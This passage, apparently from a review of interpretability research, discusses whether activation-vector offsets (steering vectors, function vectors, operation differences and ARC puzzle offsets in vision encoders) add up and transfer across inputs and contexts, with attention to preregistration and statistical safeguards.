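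Adding two personas together is less reliable. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports on all 171 pairs of 19 trait vectors, added at full strength to a model with 8 billion parameters. The traits combined constructively in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and the traits interfered destructively in 40. All 40 destructive pairs consisted of traits that the model did not show naturally but that steering could induce. Some of these failures may occur because two vectors at full strength can move the activity far from anything a prompt would produce.

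### An operation carried from numbers to letters

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tested whether the difference between two operations carries over to different symbols. It used three sets of 16 symbols: the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the binary numbers 0000 to 1111. The operations were "next" and "previous", which wrap around at the ends, and "mirror", which swaps the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. The sets have the same structure, so every step in one has a counterpart in the others.

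One case works as follows:

1. Ask Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters for the number before 3 and, separately, for the number after 3. Subtract the activation vector for "after" from the one for "before", at the point where the answer begins.
2. Ask the model for the letter after "i" and add this difference to its activation vector at the same layer.
3. Measure how far the probabilities shift from "j", the letter after "i", to "h", the letter before it.

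The letter "i" is in position 8 (counting from 0), five steps after 3, and Shan used this shift of five throughout. The shift guards against a trivial success in which the difference simply carries the answer for 3. Such a difference would favor 2 or "c", which would not help choose between "h" and "j".

The score, called recovery, is 0 if the log odds of "h" over "j" do not change, and 1 if they reach the value they have when the prompt itself asks for the previous letter. Averaged over transfers from numbers to letters and from letters to numbers, recovery was 0.554. Random vectors of the same length scored about 0.03, so the vector's direction matters. But the difference vector for a wrong pair of operations scored 0.287, about half as much as the correct one, possibly because recovery also rises when "j" becomes less likely without "h" becoming more likely. Many changes of instruction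 could cause that.

The part specific to the operation is therefore 0.267. It was uneven, at 0.375 in one direction between the two sets and 0.159 in the other. The recovery score doesn't directly measure how close the four activation vectors come to forming a parallelogram. If they formed an exact one, adding the difference would reproduce the activity for "the letter before i" at that one token. Recovery could still fall short of 1, because the prompt specifies the letter after "i" and later layers can read this through attention.

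### Why the test was fixed in advance

The recovery of 0.554 is for one of the 36 combinations that Shan considered, made from two wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six ordered changes of operation. If none had a real effect and the tests were independent, there would still be an 84% chance that at least one would pass at the usual 5% level. Correcting for 36 tests solves this only if there really were 36. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that the effective number is much larger when researchers choose the measure, the cutoff or the subset after seeing the data.

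Choices of method, data and threshold can strongly affect conclusions about the insides of neural networks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that conclusions about which circuit in GPT-2 small performs one language task flipped at a rate of 73% across defensible versions of these choices.

Shan fixed the candidates, the controls, the rule for choosing layers and the statistical correction before seeing the confirmation data. Shan used the first set of data only to choose layers 20 and 21 and to identify promising candidates. Five candidates passed in the first set and three in the confirmation data. The only one to pass in both was the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, with the operation spelled out in full. Its corrected p-value was 0.007.

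Transfer did not necessarily fail in the other 35 cases. The model had to perform the operations themselves accurately enough, with at least 14 of 16 answers correct, and only six candidates met this and the other requirements in the confirmation data. One of the six was the reverse change, from "previous" to "next". It passed on the first set of data but narrowly missed the corrected threshold on the second (p = 0.097), although a shared offset should work in reverse too.

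The safeguards have limits. Shan kept the plan in a private record instead of a public registry, so outsiders can't check when each decision was made. Both data sets contain all 16 symbols, so the confirmation used no new numbers or letters. Shan also repeated the chosen test with different software and got identical results, which makes a programming error less likely but adds no new data.

### One vector for all inputs, or one for each

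A function vector is an average, and researchers add the same one to every input. Shan instead measured a separate difference for each number and added it only to the matching letter. The distinction matters because an operation can change the activity in a regular way without moving it in the same direction for every input.

Steps around the circles of months and weekdays are examples. If a model placed the 16 answers evenly around such a circle, the differences from "next" to "previous" would average exactly zero, so adding the average difference as a fixed vector would have no effect. If the letters used the same circle, the difference measured at 3 would push "i" slightly the wrong way, because five steps around the circle rotate the difference by 112.5 degrees, which gives a cosine of −0.38.

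The transfer from 3 to "i" therefore suggests that the differences share some direction. Shan did not add the average difference as a control, so it is unclear whether measuring a separate vector for each input was necessary.

Shafran and Geva found much more variation when they calculated the best direction for promoting each of 50 concepts in different texts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles from one text to another. The cosine between them rose in later layers but stayed below 0.2 in most models. Directions with a low cosine might still promote the same concept, but when Shafran and Geva moved the best direction from one text to another, it kept at most 40% of the alignment that the second text's own best direction had.

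Function vectors have a similar limitation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that two vectors for the same relation, such as antonyms, are nearly at right angles when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. A vector from multiple-choice prompts can make the model produce an opening bracket instead of a word. So a vector can work in the setting where researchers measured it without representing the task in general.

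Averaging hides this variation, but researchers can measure it beforehand. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behavior and personality. Steering with the average difference was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions.

### Moving and recoloring a cell

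Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, looked for offsets in networks that turn images into activation vectors. They used puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after an unstated change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The networks were trained on ordinary images and not on the puzzles.

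For each puzzle, Haim and McNamee averaged the difference between the output and input activation vectors over the example pairs. They then added this offset to the new grid's activation vector and chose the nearest of all outputs in the data set. This gave the right answer 61% to 63% of the time on ARC-1, compared with 31% to 32% without the offset. When they used a simple projection of the pixels instead of activation vectors, the offset raised accuracy only from 48% to 52%.

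The offsets were about as parallel in untrained networks as in trained ones. The average angle between a puzzle's offset and the true change in its test grid was between 34 and 55 degrees in the trained networks and between 33 and 56 degrees in the untrained ones, so much of the alignment probably comes from simple features of the grids, such as their colors and sizes. The trained networks were much more sensitive to where the cells were. When Haim and McNamee shuffled the cells of the correct answer, the angle grew by 15 to 19 degrees in the trained networks but by only 5 to 7 degrees in the untrained ones.

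In an exploratory appendix, Haim and McNamee examined simpler changes in one of the trained networks, DINOv3-Large. They moved a colored cell on a 30-by-30 grid, recolored it, or did both. They used the activation vector that summarizes the whole image, mostly at layer 17 of 24 (counting from 0).

On an otherwise empty grid, they added the average offset for a movement to the average offset for a change of color. Over 458,496 combined changes, this sum had a mean cosine of 0.948 with the true change, and the error vector was 30% as long as the true change. With shuffled movements and colors, the cosine was near zero. They then added one to five stationary context cells to the grid. The table gives the results at layer 17 with five context cells.

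| Comparison | Cosine | Length of error relative to the joint change |
|---|---|---|
| Joint change, and the sum of both parts measured in the same context | 0.9977 | About 0.05 |
| Joint change, and the sum of both parts measured on an empty grid | 0.646 | 1.166 |
| Moving a cell in context, and the same move on an empty grid | 0.239 | – |
| Recoloring a cell in context, and the same recoloring on an empty grid | 0.528 | – |

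The last two rows are for context cells that share the moved cell's color or one of the two colors in the recoloring. Transfer was better when the context cells had other colors.

The parts add up almost perfectly when they are measured in the same context. But if they are measured on an empty grid, their sum predicts the size and direction of the change with an error of 1.166, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change at all.

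### Additive at one state, different at another

These results come from two parallelogram tests, and a constant offset must pass both. The first varies movement and color and keeps the context fixed. Its interaction is small, so the two changes add up on this grid. The second varies movement and context. Its four points are a cell on an empty grid, the same cell after a move, the original cell among five others, and the moved cell among the same five. The offset for the move should be the same in both contexts, but the cosine between the two offsets is only 0.239.

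A single unit that computes x² shows how this can happen. Suppose one change raises x by 0.1 and another raises it by 0.2.

| Starting value of x | Effect of adding 0.1 | Effect of adding 0.2 | Sum of the effects | Effect of adding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| −1 | −0.19 | −0.36 | −0.55 | −0.51 |

The effects are nearly additive at both starting values but have opposite signs. Any smooth function is nearly additive when the changes are small enough, because a small piece of a curve is almost straight. The slope can differ from place to place, so the effects can have opposite signs.

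Local additivity is therefore weaker evidence for reusable parts than its cosine of 0.9977 makes it seem. One cell is a small part of a 900-cell grid, so the sum might work well in many networks, including untrained ones. Haim and McNamee tested untrained networks on the puzzles but not on these single-cell changes. They also don't report the lengths of the offsets for moving and recoloring. If recoloring changes the activity far more than moving does, the sum could score well even with a poor estimate of the move.

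Larger changes are less additive even in a shared context. When Haim and McNamee added five cells to a grid that contained one, the sum of the five separate effects had a cosine of 0.905 with the joint effect, but its error was 2.249 times as long as the joint effect. These averages imply that the sum was about three times as long as the joint effect. The high cosine is also weak evidence that the sum captured where the cells were, since putting them in the wrong places only reduced it to 0.887. The network still encoded the locations, since a linear classifier could identify which of nine places a cell had been added in with 98% accuracy.

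Xu's persona experiment tests whether a persona has the same offset for two tasks, but only at the start of a conversation. A test comparable to the grid experiment would put the same four prompts after different conversations. The persona and task parts might add up after each conversation but require a different persona vector each time.

Constant offsets matter when a fixed readout must handle new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of two-valued concepts, such as whether a picture contains a cat or a person. They prove that if the classifiers work on every combination, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset they were trained on, then the representation must be a sum of parts, with the offsets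 for different concepts at right angles. They found this structure only partially in real image networks, but networks with more of it tended to generalize better.

Even when offsets vary between inputs, a fixed vector can be useful if another network adapts it to each input. Haim and McNamee trained a separate network to generate the answer to an ARC puzzle from the new grid and the puzzle's average offset. It solved 10.8% of 120 held-out ARC-1 puzzles, about as many as a version that received the full example grids (11.3%). With the offset set to zero, 88% of its answers were exact copies of the input grid. With another puzzle's offset, it changed the grid 78% of the time, but only 40% of the cells were correct, compared with 70% with the right offset.
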